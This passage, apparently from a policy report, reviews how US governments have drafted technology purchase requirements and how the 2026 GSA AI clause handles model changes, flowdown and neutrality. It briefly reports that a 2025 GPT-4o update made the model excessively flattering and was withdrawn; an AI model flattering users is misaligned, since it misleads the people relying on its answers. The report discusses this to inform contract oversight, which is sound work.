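The pharmacy could avoid this with a contract that requires its supplier to keep old versions running. Governments have written requirements into purchases of new technology for more than a century, and the results are easier to see than the effects of most laws, because it is clear whether the machine arrived and auditors often record what it cost.

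The table lists six American cases. The Army's first aeroplane and the FBI's Virtual Case File were single purchases, while the others were rules or guidelines that covered many purchases.

| Case | Text written | In force from | How it was drafted | What changed meanwhile | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army aeroplane | December 1907 | February 1908 | A short list of results, with a price that depended on speed | Inventors flew machines of quite different designs | The Army accepted an aeroplane in August 1909 |
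| Ada mandate | 1983, widened in 1987 | The same years, for new software | One named programming language, with waivers | Commercial software in other languages boomed | The Defense Department ended the mandate in 1997 |
| OSI network profile | 1986 to 1989 | August 1990 | One named family of network protocols | The internet's protocols spread | The government dropped the requirement in 1995 |
| Perry memorandum | June 1994 | At once, with some leeway for purchases under way | Results by default, with military specifications as a last resort | Congress and the department cut the staff who checked quality | Fewer major systems proved reliable, and some standards came back |
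| Voting-system guidelines | 2005 | January 2007, when federal certification was fully running | Laboratory tests against a dated edition | New editions came out in 2015 and 2021 | A maker was still applying under the 2005 edition in 2026 |
| Virtual Case File | 2001 to 2002 | June 2001 | More than 800 pages of detailed requirements | The FBI's needs changed after the attacks of September 2001 | The FBI abandoned the system in 2005 |

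### A flying machine bought by its results

The US Army advertised for an aeroplane in December 1907, when very few people had seen one fly. Its *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486* consisted mainly of 14 short numbered paragraphs. The Army left the dimensions to the manufacturer and ruled out only one technique, the use of a gasbag. The machine had to carry two people with a combined weight of about 350 pounds, and enough fuel for 125 miles. It had to stay in the air for an hour under perfect control and then land in a condition to take off again immediately.

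The Army also said how it would test all this. It would time the machine over a measured course of more than five miles, against the wind and with it, and take the average. The manufacturer got three attempts at the speed test and three at the endurance test, at its own expense and within 30 days of delivery. The Army would pay nothing until the machine passed.

The target speed was 40 miles per hour. The price rose by 10 per cent for each mile per hour above that, up to a maximum of 44, and fell by 10 per cent for each one below. The Army would reject anything slower than 36. A sliding price like this is useful when a buyer can't predict how good a new product will be, because the purchase can still go ahead if the buyer's guess is somewhat wrong.

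The Wright brothers signed the contract on 10 February 1908, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright Brothers, 1907*. A propeller broke during trials that September, and the crash killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, a passenger. The Army gave the Wrights more time and accepted a new machine the following August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army’s Specification No. 486* puts the price at $25,000 plus a $5,000 speed bonus, which corresponds to 42 miles per hour on the Army's scale.

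In July 1909, during the last trials, Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a monoplane that looked very little like the Wrights' biplane. The specification would have let the Army buy a monoplane that met the same numbers. So when the Army enforced the specification, it could still use it to identify the right machines, anyone with a stopwatch could check its main requirements, and a machine that passed could do what the Army wanted.

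Some of the wording was much vaguer. The machine was supposed to be simple enough for an intelligent man to master "within a reasonable length of time", which gave the Army no specific limit to test against. The Army partly solved this by requiring the manufacturer to train two men at no extra charge.

The numbers were also less ambitious than they seem, because an Army officer had already asked the Wrights what they could supply and the specification reflected their answers. Still, the Wrights had not yet carried a passenger or flown at 40 miles per hour. The Army had to test the machine only once, because an aeroplane stays much the same after delivery. A buyer of a chatbot that changes every four weeks would have to repeat its tests with every version.

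### Two mandates that named a technology

In the 1970s the Defense Department had software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects, by one widely cited estimate. Often only a system's original developer could maintain it. The department therefore designed a new language, Ada. In 1983 it required Ada for new mission-critical software, such as programs that control weapons, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote. A project could use another approved language with a waiver.

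The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) describes how the software market changed after the department wrote this rule. At the time, the department was a dominant buyer of software, and most new software was custom-made. By the mid-1990s companies were selling ready-made databases, networking programs and user interfaces, and little of this software was written in Ada. Fewer than 5 per cent of professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada, and a survey found courses in it at only 6 of the 53 leading computer science departments.

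The mandate passed the second part of the test for a meaningful requirement, because it is easy to tell whether a program is written in Ada. Many projects disobeyed it anyway. In 1994, Ada made up a third of the department's mission-critical code in languages of its general type, and C, which had never been on the approved list, made up 22 per cent.

Officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. Most requests succeeded, so the National Research Council concluded that many projects had never requested a waiver. Some managers feared that a request would reflect badly on them and used Ada where it wasn't worth the cost. Others gave up good tools for designing screens because the tools didn't produce Ada code.

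The department allowed waivers to keep the mandate flexible, but its officials lacked the expertise to judge all the requests they would have received if everyone had obeyed it. An exemption process needs enough qualified staff to handle everyone who might reasonably apply.

It is harder to say whether the mandate achieved its purpose. The department ended up with fewer languages, but the whole industry was consolidating at the time. The committee believed that Ada produced better software for weapons at a lower lifetime cost, but conceded that the data alone couldn't prove it. Its members included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products, which is a reason for some caution.

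The National Research Council recommended keeping the mandate for warfighting software and dropping it elsewhere. The department was planning to end its support for Ada while still requiring suppliers to use it, so the council also told it to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support or drop the requirement entirely. Requiring an unpopular technology has a hidden cost, since the buyer may have to pay to maintain it. The department went further than the council had advised in April 1997, when Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, abolished the mandate and told projects to choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one of the candidates.

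The government made a similar bet on network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, because it wanted machines from different manufacturers to work together. In September 1986, according to *History of Computer Communications*, representatives of 19 government organisations began to draft a common profile based on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols from international standards bodies. The government adopted the profile in February 1989 and enforced it from August 1990, almost four years after the first meeting. *GOSIP Overview* explains that agencies had to specify the profile when they bought new networking products or made major upgrades, although suppliers had few certified products and those were immature.

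Meanwhile, more and more networks used TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet. The columnist Bradner (1994) compared the government's choice to naming an official toothpaste of the Olympic Games, except that the government paid the suppliers instead of being paid by them. In May 1994 an expert panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs. A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement.

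In 1994, an auditor could still have checked whether a purchase order mentioned the OSI profile. But mentioning it would no longer have done much to serve the rule's original purpose of helping an agency's computers communicate with everyone else's. If the rule had required equipment to exchange files and messages with products from several other manufacturers, TCP/IP equipment would have qualified as soon as it could do so.

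The replacement text was far more durable, partly because it required so little. It said that agencies "should" use open, voluntary standards, and it cited several documents in their current editions "or subsequent versions". Agencies could follow that advice for decades, but it would be hard to prove that one had broken it.

Requiring a specific technology can work. In 1982 the Defense Department made TCP/IP the standard for its own networks, and on 1 January 1983 it switched over the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. That mandate was as prescriptive as the later one for OSI, but engineers already had working TCP/IP software, and the department controlled the network. A legislature that wants to require a specific AI technique should therefore at least wait until several suppliers have it working.

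### The Perry memorandum

By the 1990s the Defense Department had thousands of military specifications, which often described exactly how to make a part. Defense Secretary William Perry argued that they isolated military suppliers from the rest of industry and left weapons with older technology than commercial products (Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*).

In June 1994 he reversed the default. The Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (1994) required officials to describe what a product must do or, if that wasn't practicable, to use a standard from outside the government. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, and normally needed a waiver to do so.

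The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* says the preference for performance requirements predates Perry, contrary to a widely held belief. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) found that the department had been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with modest success. Perry's main innovation was to require extra paperwork for using them. The Army Materiel Command later reprinted his memorandum in a guide to performance specifications, with the 1907 aeroplane specification as the next appendix.

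The memorandum also dealt with chains of references, which the EU's request for AI standards tells drafters to avoid. Perry made the documents cited in an equipment specification binding, but treated any documents that those cited in turn as guidance unless the contract cited them directly. An AI standard could copy this simple rule.

One side effect was confusion about Ada, because the language was itself a military standard. A later memo, reproduced in Bassman's *Use of Ada*, had to restate that custom defence software must be written in Ada. For almost three years, the department generally told suppliers to choose their own methods but still prescribed their programming language.

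At a workshop in 2000, the National Academies heard that the policy had worked well in many areas but had caused concern about specifications for materials and manufacturing processes. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) cites a department estimate that the share of operational tests of major systems that met their reliability requirements fell from 41 per cent between 1985 and 1990 to 20 per cent between 1996 and 2000. A senior official, Frank Kendall, told the council's workshop that the problem had become very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms eliminated sets of military standards and the department gave up much of its oversight.

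These figures don't prove that performance specifications made weapons less reliable. Major weapons take many years to develop, so many of the systems tested in the late 1990s must have been designed before Perry acted. Most tests had also fallen short in the 1980s, when military specifications were still the norm. In the same report, only 30 per cent of 170 systems reviewed since 1985 had failed to demonstrate the required reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate. The two figures probably cover different systems or rely on different definitions of failure.

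The Defense Science Board (2008), a panel that advises the department, found that the armed services had largely abandoned a practice called reliability growth in the mid-to-late 1990s. Since about 1980, they had required suppliers to test a system from the start of development, find out why it broke and fix the causes as they went. The board thought they might have abandoned the practice because of the loss of experienced staff and a short-sighted attempt to save money, rather than because of the reform itself. Between 1991 and 2007, the Army cut the number of civilians running its developmental tests from 5,610 to 3,076, and the number of soldiers from 1,836 to 61.

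Reliability growth was a management-based requirement because it made suppliers run a process for finding faults. Many contracts also kept a performance requirement, a reliability figure that the system had to meet. But the department could only check that figure properly on a nearly finished system, when redesign was most expensive, and officials were then reluctant to enforce it. Half of the 52 systems that the Pentagon's testing office evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability threshold, and the department cancelled none of them.

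The Army could refuse to pay in 1908, but the government had agreed to reimburse the supplier's costs in 20 of the 21 American space and missile programmes that GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) examined. All 21 had had trouble with defective parts or materials. On one communications satellite, faulty electronics contributed to a launch delay of almost two years, and repeating a single test cost about $250 million. The government usually paid to fix such problems, so a supplier that missed a requirement could be paid again to meet it.

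The requirement still covered the intended systems, and a test could still show whether they complied. But it did little to reduce the risk because the test came late and failing it had few consequences for the supplier. The board recommended putting a reliability figure and a reliability-growth programme into every contract, and writing a new military standard for suppliers to follow.

The Air Force had already begun to restore military standards for satellites. For GPS III, a new generation of navigation satellites, it also sent more officials to the factory and held more design reviews than it had for the previous generation. GAO noted in 2011 that the programme had reported no significant problem with parts, but it was too early for such problems to appear. In 2016 the Air Force learned that a supplier had not properly tested some of the capacitors, a familiar fault that the old standards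 and closer oversight had not prevented.

### Voting machines certified to old rules

The Election Assistance Commission, a US federal agency, publishes guidelines for voting machines and certifies models that pass laboratory tests against them. States decide whether to require certification. The commission adopted its first edition in 2005 and a minor revision in 2015. For about four years in between, it had too few members to vote on new guidelines.

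Version 2.0 followed on 10 February 2021. It requires that an undetected software error be unable to cause an undetectable change in an election result, which in practice usually means keeping paper records that officials can recount. The 2005 edition had allowed paperless machines.

No voting machine was certified to the new edition until more than four years after the Election Assistance Commission adopted it. The commission's *The EAC Announces First Certified Voting System to Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2025) reported the first certification, of Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, in July 2025. Six counties and cities in Virginia were due to use it for the first time in November 2026, 69 months after adoption, according to Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®*.

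Older models kept their certificates. Since late 2023 the Election Assistance Commission has accepted entirely new systems only under version 2.0, but makers can still update an old system under the edition to which it was first certified. In 2026 the commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* listed an application for one such system, ClearVote 2.6, under the 2005 edition, so anyone who bought it once it was certified would get a machine that met 21-year-old rules.

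There are good reasons to keep old voting machines in use. Counties buy them with scarce public money and expect to use them for a decade or more, and a sudden cut-off could leave voters without machines shortly before an election. A small update that fixes a security flaw is better than none, and a maker might not bother with one if it first had to redesign the whole product.

But under this arrangement, voters can no longer learn much from the word "certified". The 2005 edition still covers voting machines, and laboratories can still test against it. It is much less clear whether a machine that passes is protected against the attacks the commission was worried about when it wrote version 2.0. The requirement therefore passes the first two parts of the test and may fail the third.

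In January 2026 the Election Assistance Commission announced that it will remove a model from its list once no jurisdiction uses it and the manufacturer has stopped supporting it (*End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy*, 2026). This doesn't retire any machines that voters still use. An expiry date on each certificate, announced many years ahead, would do that. However, such a date would have been risky between 2010 and 2014, because certificates could have lapsed while the commission was unable to adopt replacement rules.

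### The Virtual Case File

In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to modernise the software its agents used to manage investigations. The original plan was to put a web page in front of the old system, but after the attacks of September 2001 the FBI decided to replace the system with a new one, the Virtual Case File. The contract was therefore in force well before anyone had finished writing the requirements.

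The requirements document that followed ran to more than 800 pages and described the system down to the buttons on individual screens. The requirements were not stable, although people often cite the project as an example of requirements that were too rigid. FBI staff kept asking for changes after they saw parts of the system, and SAIC kept working without a settled design.

SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, and the FBI refused to accept it. An arbitrator later attributed 19 of the 59 disputed problems to changes in the FBI's requirements and the other 40 to SAIC's mistakes. The FBI gave up on the system in 2005, after spending about $170 million on it, including roughly $100 million on software it could not use.

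An inspector could, in principle, have checked all the hundreds of pages of requirements and still not known whether an agent could find a suspect's file, only whether a button was in the right place. Detailed requirements for screens and menus also become outdated as soon as users want to work differently, whereas "an agent can find every document about a person within a minute" would still have applied after several redesigns.

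Performance requirements can also be too demanding in combination. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which reviewed American purchasing for Congress, traced the cost overruns, delays and poor performance of major systems to combinations of performance requirements that an agency had believed achievable. Each requirement might look reasonable alone, but together they left suppliers little room to innovate. The Army avoided this in 1907 by requiring only a few numbers and stating several other wishes as things the machine "should" do.

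In 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to deliver its next attempt, Sentinel, in four phases, so that agents could use the early parts before the later ones were ready. By the summer of 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget and had only two of the four phases. It then took over the work with a much smaller team, which built and demonstrated a piece of the system every two weeks. Agents throughout the FBI began using Sentinel in July 2012.

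Shorter steps seem to have helped, but several other things changed at the same time. The FBI's own staff took charge, they had learned from two earlier attempts, and they could reuse some of what Lockheed Martin had built. Sentinel also shows that dividing a contract into phases isn't enough if each phase takes more than a year.

### Evidence from larger samples

The Virtual Case File was an extreme case of a common problem. Capers Jones, an American researcher who collected data on software projects for decades, estimated that requirements typically grow by about 1 to 3 per cent a month after the parties have agreed on them. If they grow by a fraction $c$ each month, the work has increased after $n$ months by a factor of

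$$(1 + c)^n.$$

If requirements grow by 2 per cent a month, a two-year project ends up about 60 per cent larger than its contract described, and a three-year project about twice as large. At 1 per cent, the two-year project grows by 27 per cent. Jones's figures come largely from his consulting work, so outsiders can't check them well. They also measure only growth, so a project that drops one requirement for every one it adds would show none, even though much of the original text was out of date.

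Large overruns are also concentrated in a minority of projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects, most of them in the public sector. The average project cost 27 per cent more than planned, but one in six overran by an average of 200 per cent, so the other five-sixths must have come in slightly under budget as a group. The main danger for a buyer is therefore the occasional very large overrun, and the ability to stop one early is valuable.

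That is the best argument for modular contracts, which divide a large purchase into small ones that each deliver something usable. A buyer who sees that the first module doesn't work can stop before paying for the rest, or rewrite the requirements for the second. Modular contracts also shorten the time between writing a requirement and enforcing it. At 2 per cent growth a month, requirements for a six-month module grow by only about 13 per cent before delivery.

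There is little direct evidence that modular contracts do better than single ones. Congress told federal agencies in 1996 to divide large IT purchases where practicable, but many didn't. When congressional auditors examined 89 IT investments at five agencies in 2014, White House policy required projects to deliver something usable every six months, but about three-quarters had no plan to do so. The projects that agencies do divide are often smaller or simpler, so they would probably have gone better anyway. No study appears to have randomly assigned comparable projects to modular and single contracts, and agencies seem unlikely to agree to one.

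The evidence on performance-based service contracts is somewhat better. Under these contracts, an agency pays for results such as clean offices or working computers and doesn't prescribe how many staff the contractor uses. In 1998 the White House's procurement policy office reported on 26 contracts, worth $585 million, that agencies had converted to this form. Prices fell by 15 per cent on average, and agencies' satisfaction rose by 18 per cent.

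These are large effects, but agencies had volunteered the contracts, and the office compared each one only with the contract it replaced. Some of the saving may have come from asking suppliers to bid again, which can lower a price even if the wording stays the same. The services were also easier to judge than software, because a manager can see that an office is dirty but may not notice for months that a program gives wrong answers.

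In 2002 congressional auditors examined 25 contracts that five agencies had recorded as performance-based, and found that only nine had all the features such contracts were supposed to have. A comparison based on the agencies' own labels would therefore have mixed many ordinary contracts into the performance-based group, making any real difference between the two types look smaller.

### Drafting, money and skill

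The government technology purchases that are easiest to find are mostly failures, because inspectors and journalists look into a system that wastes $170 million, but hardly anyone writes the history of a payroll program that worked. Only one of the six cases here is a clear success, and it is famous mainly because it involved the Wright brothers. Readers can learn from these cases how a requirement goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

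Buyers also tend to change other practices when they change how they write requirements. The new GPS satellites had stricter standards than the old ones, but the Air Force also used more mature technology, refused to add requirements after signing and kept more of its own people at the factory. If the new satellites turn out better, nobody will be able to say how much of the improvement came from the stricter standards. The same problem applies to the 1990s, when the Defense Department loosened its requirements while losing the staff who could have checked the results.

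Competition matters as well. Several inventors bid for the Army's 1907 contract, and the Army could have kept its money if none had succeeded. The FBI had no working alternative to the Virtual Case File and badly needed a new system after September 2001, so a threat to walk away would not have been very convincing.

The buyer's skill is the only factor for which there is some causal evidence. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied American federal contracts for services and construction. Competent offices might handle easier purchases, so the study used deaths among certain employees as a source of change in competence unrelated to the contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Wording may still matter, since a skilled office probably writes better requirements too.

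In *Department of Defense Policies and Procedures for the Acquisition of Information Technology*, the Defense Science Board therefore called for both a separate purchasing process and more skilled buyers. Skilled buyers are especially necessary for performance requirements. An official with a checklist can confirm that a program is written in Ada, but finding out whether it works requires someone who can design and run a good test. An agency without such a person may be safer buying a product that other customers have already tested than writing an ambitious specification of its own.

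## Contract clauses for buying AI

A contract can keep up with AI better than a statute because it ends sooner. A buyer who signs for two years can rewrite every term at renewal, or change one earlier if the supplier agrees. No legislature has to vote, and a badly drafted term affects one purchase instead of a whole industry.

An AI product may change faster than the contract for it. A chatbot's supplier usually runs the model on its own computers or rents it from a developer, so the supplier or developer can replace the model after the buyer has tested it and signed. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 14 months old. A buyer who had signed a two-year contract for it on the day it was released would have needed another model for the last ten months.

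### Three versions of a federal clause

In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for agencies across the federal government, wrote a standard clause for buying AI, numbered 552.239-7001. It circulated a draft in March, published a heavily revised one in June and released the final text at the end of September, to take effect on 19 October.

| | March | June | October |
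|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems | Large language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products the government buys in which a large language model is a material feature |
| Which other companies have duties | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
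| How long the government can suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | No stated limit |
| What the supplier owes for decommissioning after certain terminations for cause | Reasonable costs | Costs up to a percentage left blank | Costs up to 25 per cent of the order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used a 2022 statute's definition of an AI system, so it would have covered a program that scores benefit claims for fraud as well as a chatbot. The June draft applied only to large language models, which it defined as generative models that learn from vast, diverse datasets and answer prompts in natural language.

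The June draft also exempted language models inside common commercial products such as word processors. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) calls this an important concession to industry. The exemption was less new than it looked, because the 2022 statute already left such products out of its definition. Readers of the March draft had to look up the statute to learn this.

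In October, GSA partly reversed the concession. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text covers chatbots, agents, document and productivity tools with a built-in language model, and similar products. It doesn't apply to a language model that a contractor uses only internally.

This wording names both a technique and the products that use it. It should be easy to apply as long as chatbots and agents run on large language models. If suppliers switch to another kind of model, the phrase "similar systems" may not help, because a large language model must still be a material feature of those systems. The narrower scope also means that the agency already has no right to be told when a supplier retrains a fraud-scoring program after award, which is as easy to do as replacing a chatbot's model.

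### From roles to data

The company that signs a government AI contract, called the prime contractor, often depends on several other companies. One develops the model, another hosts it, and a third connects it to the agency's files. The prime contractor has to pass some of its duties on to these companies. Procurement lawyers call this "flowdown".

In March GSA made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. In June it defined four roles and wrote separate duties for each, so a company that both developed and operated a model would have had to follow both roles' duties.

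The revised GSA AI clause drew more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many of them critical. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints from both ends of the supply chain. Nvidia objected that companies publishing models for anyone to download may never see government data and could not carry out duties to protect it. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform responsible for how those models behave.

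Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this. The final clause does not define the four roles. It now defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. Roles still matter a little, because the requirement to pass the clause's terms down applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model.

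The new test should stay useful longer than the old one because AI companies often take on new roles. A firm that only hosted models last year may be training them now. An auditor can usually use contracts and network records to determine who receives the data. The test also covers most of the companies that could change the model during the contract. A developer that can replace the model behind a running service normally runs that service, so it receives the data. If the contractor has instead downloaded the model and runs its own copy, the developer can't alter that copy.

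Contractors do not have to pass GSA's rules on foreign ownership and control down for models whose code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are all public. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that models with only public weights get no such exception. This leaves unsettled a complaint from the trade association PSC (2026), which had called the June flowdown duties unworkable for the developers of those models.

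### What happens when the model changes

The final clause gives the government several rights over a changing model:

- The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens the model's safeguards. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found.
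- Before the contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it.
- The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after people have relied on bad answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Under this clause, a contractor could have sent its notice after the withdrawal and still met the deadline. A contractor that seldom tests its product will also identify fewer changes, and so have fewer to report.

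The government's own tests are the best protection against this. An agency can run them every week without waiting for a notice, and under the March and June drafts it could keep the questions secret, but it needs staff to write the questions and judge the answers. Zava says an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own tests.

The right to try a successor for 30 days is also weaker than it sounds. The contractor need only make reasonable efforts to provide the trial, and if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. If the developer gives 61 days' notice, the agency might hear about it with 54 days left. A 30-day evaluation would then leave 24 days to fix any problems or find another supplier.

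The March and June versions let the government suspend use only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The final version lets it suspend use without citing such a problem or setting an end date. This is useful if an agency's tests uncover something dangerous, but an agency that depends on the chatbot may hesitate to switch it off.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. Suppliers commonly use such terms to reserve the right to alter a product whenever they like.

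### Political neutrality and a leftover reference

One of the most disputed duties was political neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft turned this into a duty on contractors, requiring their AI to be truthful and "a neutral, nonpartisan tool". A contractor that failed to comply risked losing the contract and paying to decommission the system.

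GSA cut most of this from the final version. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

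But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant and wanted requirements that contractors could understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much less harmful, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. Their concern is reasonable, because a duty that neither side can define is hard to check, and an official who can suspend the product at any time has little reason to define it.

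GSA also deleted the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause but kept the requirement that contractors supply documents about them on request. This is a typical drafting mistake and is easy to fix.

GSA went ahead with the rule even though Palantir wanted it withdrawn entirely. Palantir argued that the agency had no authority to make a rule for the entire government and that its terms conflicted with normal commercial practice.

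### Binding before formal rulemaking

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an instruction to its purchasing officers to depart from the agency's published regulations for a whole class of contracts. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), officers may use the new text immediately and must use it from the effective date. The text remains in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Formal rulemaking comes later, with another round of public comments.

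The clause therefore became mandatory for new purchases about seven and a half months after the March draft. Existing contracts don't change automatically, but an officer can add the clause to one "with appropriate consideration", which means the supplier must get something in return, such as money or a longer contract. This may make updating old contracts expensive for a government.

Speed has other drawbacks. GSA can withdraw a deviation as quickly as it issued it, so a supplier that has redesigned its product to comply can't be sure the rule will last. GSA also doesn't plan to publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new regulations, and suggests that people use AI tools to compare them. But it held two rounds of comments on this clause first, so the public had more say than it often gets on a document that can be issued this quickly.

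Under a useful rule in GSA's regulations, a citation to a statute or an executive order includes later amendments unless the text provides otherwise. Because these dynamic references are to public documents, no private committee can change a supplier's duties, but the government can, and it is also the customer. The March draft would have gone further by requiring contractors, on request and as far as possible, to implement any AI directives that the White House budget office issued during the contract.

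### The budget office's memoranda and the European clauses

The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contractual clauses for AI in 2023 and updated them in March 2025 to match the final AI Act.

| | GSA clause | US memorandum M-25-22 | EU model clauses |
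|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Products built on large language models | AI systems in general, except common products with AI inside | AI systems as the AI Act defines them, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for others |
| Who must comply | The supplier | Agencies, which write terms for suppliers | The supplier, if the buyer chooses to use the clauses |
| Changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change, and a trial of the successor | Notice before the supplier adds new AI features | Updated documentation after a substantial modification |
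| Checks by the buyer | Its own automated tests | Continuing tests and monitoring | Audits |

The memorandum doesn't bind suppliers until an agency turns it into a contract term, so its effect depends on thousands of purchasing officers. It does call for notice before a new feature arrives, which is better timing than under the GSA clause. It replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued only about six months earlier. M-25-21 also requires agencies to assess and test "high-impact" AI before using it, and to stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices.

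Of the three sets of clauses, only the European ones have a natural place for a numerical requirement. The parties write the required level of accuracy in an annex, which fills the gap left by Article 15 of the AI Act, where the requirement is "appropriate" accuracy. But the clauses borrow the Act's concept of substantial modification, so a buyer may not receive new documents when the supplier makes many small changes. They also leave price, liability and most other commercial terms to the main contract, and a buyer needs those terms to get out of a purchase that has gone wrong.

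### Keeping one version or accepting upgrades

A buyer can insist on one fixed version of a model or accept whichever version the supplier considers current. With a fixed version, the buyer keeps using the product it tested. This suits work that needs consistency, such as deciding benefit claims, where two people with the same circumstances should get the same answer even if one applies in March and the other in June.

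Upgrades can make a product worse at a particular task even if they improve it overall. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent. Few government offices need a chatbot for this task, and a different prompt might have given a different result. But customers who sent the same question to "GPT-4" in both months would have had no reason to expect such a drop.

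A fixed version has the opposite problem, because the world changes and it doesn't. Attackers find new ways to get past its safeguards, the law it explains may be amended, and better models appear. If progress continues at the current pace, a fixed model's time horizon after two years would be about a hundredth of the best available model's. That gap matters a great deal for a tool that looks for security flaws, though it may not for a chatbot that explains opening hours.

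Many buyers can't keep a version for that long anyway. If a developer retires each model 14 months after release, a two-year contract that starts with a brand-new model needs one replacement. A contract that starts with a six-month-old model needs one after eight months and another after 22, or sooner if the first replacement isn't brand new. A buyer can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but then it needs staff to maintain the model, and nobody else will fix the model's weaknesses.

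Even if a contract keeps the model the same, the supplier can still change the chatbot's instructions, filters and tools, or have software route each question to one of several models. The GSA clause requires a summary of routing decisions and other intermediate steps, to the extent that the system records them. An agency can use this to find out which model gave a bad answer. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which should stop officials from treating it as one.

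For most buyers, the best choice is to keep the whole product unchanged between tests and allow upgrades that pass. This takes more work than either alternative, and the old version must stay available while the buyer tests the new one.

### Who may restrict a model after purchase

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over who controls a model once the government is using it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", and the government later ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court as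 retaliation for its speech, and the government defended it on national-security grounds.

GSA's drafts dealt with the same question. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes in the contract but kept the ban on such refusals. Whichever side a drafter favours, it is safer to list the permitted uses before signing, and to state who can add a restriction later and whether the other side can then end the contract.

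### A two-year chatbot contract

The hypothetical clause below is for a public pension office buying a chatbot for 2027 and 2028. It keeps each version unchanged until the next one passes a test. It is also partly based on GSA's June draft, which called for advance notice of planned changes and immediate notice of emergency ones.

> 1. Outcome: No more than 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers and actions may be seriously wrong, meaning that someone who relied on them could lose money or miss a deadline.
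> 2. Test: The Office draws 1,000 enquiries at random from the previous three months, and its caseworkers mark how the chatbot handles them. The chatbot passes with 12 or fewer serious errors. The supplier gets two attempts for each change, each with new enquiries, and may make corrections between them.
> 3. Change notice: The supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards. If it learns that a developer will retire the model, it must tell the Office within two working days. It may make an urgent security repair at once if it tells the Office the same day.
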